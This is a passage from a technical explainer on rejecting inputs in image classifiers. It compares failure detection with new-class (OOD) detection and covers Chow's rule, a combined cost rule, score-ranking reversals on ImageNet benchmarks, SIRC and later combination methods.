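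New-class detection also has a more stable target, since the same test set works for every classifier with the same labels. In failure detection, the inputs to reject are the classifier's own mistakes, so they differ between classifiers. Jaeger and colleagues warn that a method which makes a classifier less accurate can still score well on AUROC if the extra mistakes are easy to detect. They prefer AURC because it also penalizes the extra mistakes.

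Even Jaeger and colleagues exclude misclassified inputs from known classes when they test detection of new classes. In ordinary OOD tests, a detector scores higher for accepting these inputs. If it were penalised for accepting them instead, its score for new-class detection would also depend on how well it detects mistakes.

The images a model gets wrong also aren't necessarily the most useful ones to label. Paplhám and colleagues tested this with regret, the amount by which the classifier's prediction is worse than the best possible one. On a group of specialised image collections, choosing the images with the highest true regret was generally no better than choosing at random. The experiment used images from known classes, so it doesn't show how best to collect examples of new ones. But it does suggest that developers who want training data should use a score suited to selecting it.

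### Chow's rule

If every input belongs to a known class, the best way to reject mistakes is the rule that Chow worked out. Let p be the true probability of the most likely label. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1 − c and a rejection costs c. Accepting the input has an expected cost of (1 − c)(1 − p), so the system should reject it when

1 − p > c / (1 − c)

With c = 0.2, the right-hand side is 0.25, so the system rejects any input whose top label has a probability below 75%.

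The ideal score for detecting mistakes is 1 − p, and 1 − MSP is the classifier's estimate of it. This helps explain why MSP is hard to beat at this task.

Failure detection also changes the right decision for the earlier photograph A, which was equally likely to show a cat or a dog. An OOD detector should accept A, but a failure detector may well reject it, because any label would be wrong at least 52% of the time. MSP's ranking of B, the probable fox, as safer than A is still wrong, because the label "cat" for B would be wrong 91% of the time.

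### Combining the two reasons to reject

Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, study systems that should reject both mistakes on known classes and inputs from new classes. Narasimhan and colleagues derive the best rule for this task. They use three costs:

- c_in for rejecting an ID input
- c_out for accepting an OOD input
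- 1 − c_in − c_out for accepting an ID input and labelling it wrongly

For an input x, the expected cost of accepting is (1 − c_in − c_out)(1 − p) p_ID(x) + c_out p_OOD(x), and the cost of rejecting is c_in p_ID(x). Dividing both by p_ID(x) gives the rule:

reject x if (1 − c_in − c_out)(1 − p) + c_out × p_OOD(x) / p_ID(x) > c_in

The first term measures uncertainty about the label, and the second contains the likelihood ratio. Setting c_out to zero gives Chow's rule. Setting c_in + c_out to 1 gives mistakes on known classes zero weight, so the rule depends only on the likelihood ratio.

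With c_in and c_out both at 0.2, the rule becomes 0.6(1 − p) + 0.2 × ratio > 0.2. The last two columns of the table show the special cases, again with c_in = 0.2, which puts both of their thresholds at 0.25:

| Top-label probability | Likelihood ratio | Left-hand side | Combined rule | Chow's rule | Likelihood ratio alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.24 + 0.02 = 0.26 | Reject | Reject | Accept |
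| 0.95 | 1.5 | 0.03 + 0.30 = 0.33 | Reject | Accept | Reject |
| 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.05 | Accept | Accept | Accept |

The first input looks familiar, but its label is uncertain. The second would have a clear label if it belonged to a known class, but it probably doesn't.

The two terms can also justify rejection together when neither would alone. For example, an input with a top-label probability of 0.8 and a ratio of 0.5 gives 0.12 + 0.10 = 0.22, so the system should reject it.

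Developers know neither p nor the likelihood ratio. Narasimhan and colleagues suggest substituting existing scores, such as MSP for the first term and an OOD score for the second. If developers have a mixed sample of ID and OOD inputs, they can instead train a model to estimate both.

The rule also assumes that every known-class input comes from the training distribution, so it doesn't directly cover sketches of dogs. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) avoids this restriction by comparing only two distributions, one for inputs that the model gets right and one for inputs that it gets wrong, and each can include any kind of shift. But it is hard to estimate which inputs the model will get wrong when the inputs change.

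### Why the ranking of scores reverses

On ImageNet-OOD, maximum logit slightly beats MSP at detecting new classes, with an AUROC of 80.5% against 79.8%. For failure detection, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky found the opposite, with 84.1% for maximum logit and 86.9% for MSP. The first column of the table gives these results for other scores too. The remaining columns replace the ordinary photographs of known classes with shifted ones, and the new classes always come from ImageNet-OOD:

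| Score | Ordinary photographs | Corrupted photographs | Renditions | Sketches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | 86.9% | 80.8% | 76.1% | 76.8% |
| Maximum logit | 84.1% | 76.9% | 68.9% | 72.6% |
| Energy | 83.1% | 75.5% | 66.4% | 70.9% |
| Max-Cosine | 84.8% | 73.5% | 71.5% | 72.6% |
| ViM | 82.5% | 70.7% | 67.1% | 64.7% |
| ASH-B | 81.0% | 67.7% | 71.7% | 70.4% |
| Nearest neighbour | 55.0% | 51.9% | 52.7% | 47.2% |

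MSP leads in every column. This is puzzling at first, because both tasks require rejecting the same new-class images. The only change is that misclassified ordinary photographs move from the "accept" group to the "reject" group.

Xia and Bouganis explain how that can reverse the ranking. A score can improve its AUROC for OOD detection by making new classes look less familiar or by making misclassified ID inputs look more familiar. The second way makes failure detection worse.

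Suppose a classifier labels 80% of ID photographs correctly. With uncertainty score P, an OOD photograph scores higher than a correctly labelled ID photograph 90% of the time and higher than a misclassified one 50% of the time. P's AUROC for OOD detection is therefore 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%. Score Q also reaches 90% against correctly labelled photographs, but it gives misclassified ones lower uncertainty scores, so OOD photographs score higher than those 65% of the time. Its AUROC is 85%, three points higher than P's, even though Q is no better at separating new classes from correctly labelled photographs.

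Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky found this pattern when they compared MSP with maximum logit. The two scores ranked the ImageNet-OOD images almost identically, but maximum logit rated misclassified ImageNet photographs as more familiar than MSP did. Xia and Bouganis found the same for energy, using iNaturalist photographs of plants and animals as the new classes. Energy did better than MSP in the usual OOD test, but not when they compared the new classes only with ID images that the classifier had labelled correctly.

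The choice of threshold can hide this too. Averly and Chao set it to accept 95% of the ID inputs that the model labels correctly, instead of the usual 95% of all ID inputs. This allows a stricter threshold, since many of the additional rejections are mistakes. Every score they tested then missed fewer new-class images, and MSP improved most, reaching about the same level as the newer scores. No score was best at detecting new classes with every model, but MSP was generally best at detecting mistakes on both ordinary and covariate-shifted images.

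### SIRC: adding a second score to MSP

Xia and Bouganis wanted to improve the detection of new classes without losing MSP's ability to detect mistakes. Their method, Softmax Information Retaining Combination (SIRC), multiplies the softmax uncertainty by a factor that grows when the features look unusual. With MSP as the first score, it is

u(x) = (1 − MSP) × [1 + exp(−b(s − a))]

Here s is a second score that tends to be lower for OOD inputs, such as the overall size of the features or the negative of the residual (the part of the features that lies outside the main directions of the training data). Developers set a to three standard deviations below the average of s on ID data and b to 1 divided by that standard deviation, so they need no OOD examples.

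For an input with an average s, the factor is 1 + exp(−3) ≈ 1.05, so SIRC behaves almost exactly like MSP. For an input whose s is five standard deviations below average, the factor is 1 + exp(2) ≈ 8.4. A prediction with 95% confidence then has an uncertainty score of 0.05 × 8.4 = 0.42, about the same score as a prediction with 60% confidence and an average s.

The next table shows results for ResNet-50 networks trained on 200 ImageNet classes, at thresholds that accept 95% of correctly labelled ID images. Lower is better in both columns, and the last one is an average over nine OOD sets:

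| Score | Misclassified ID images accepted | OOD images accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | 52% | 43% |
| Softmax entropy | 54% | 38% |
| Energy | 70% | 35% |
| ViM | 78% | 38% |
| SIRC, MSP and residual | 52% | 35% |
| SIRC, entropy and residual | 54% | 30% |

SIRC with MSP rejected as many new-class images as energy did, without accepting more mistakes than MSP. SIRC also did little harm when its second score was useless. On frames from colonoscopy videos, for example, the residual did worse than guessing. ViM, which adds the residual to energy, accepted 30 percentage points more of these frames than energy alone. Adding the residual to entropy through SIRC raised the share accepted by less than one point.

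The average overstates how much SIRC would help with realistic new classes. About 60% of the improvement over MSP came from a single set of random noise images, where the miss rate fell from 57% to 11%. On new classes chosen to resemble the known ones, the miss rate stayed at 60%.

SIRC's formula also differs from the best rule because it multiplies the two reasons for rejection instead of adding them. It can therefore accept a very strange input if the classifier is confident enough. For example, if MSP is exactly 1, the uncertainty score is zero whatever the features are.

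### Later combinations

In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) propose CANARY, a similar combination with a different second score. It checks whether the features are unusual for the predicted class, rather than for the training data as a whole as SIRC does. CANARY removes the main directions of variation from the features, then measures the distance to correctly classified training images from that class. It converts this distance and MSP to percentiles and combines them using a weight chosen on ordinary validation images.

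Shin and Kim tested CANARY on covariate-shifted images of known classes, across five models. It matched or beat MSP at ranking correct answers above mistakes in 382 of 385 comparisons. But the improvements were often small, especially where MSP already worked well. For two versions of the same transformer, AUROC rose by 0.42 percentage points for the version with the weaker MSP and by 0.08 for the other. The tests contained no new classes, so they don't show whether CANARY would reject them.

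Another option is to keep the two scores separate. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule that accepts a prediction only if it passes one threshold for OOD detection and another for likely mistakes. This lets a system record why it rejected an input, which would help developers who want to collect new classes. But separate thresholds can't add up moderate doubts from the two scores as the combined rule does. If the thresholds allowed a top-label probability of 0.8 and a likelihood ratio of 0.5, the system would accept the earlier input that had both values.

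In their tests on OpenOOD, two scores gave better results than one. Part of this advantage is automatic, because their main measure uses the pair of thresholds that works best on the test data, and one threshold can always be set so loosely that it has no effect. The second score clearly helped on far-OOD images but added little to MSP on near-OOD images.
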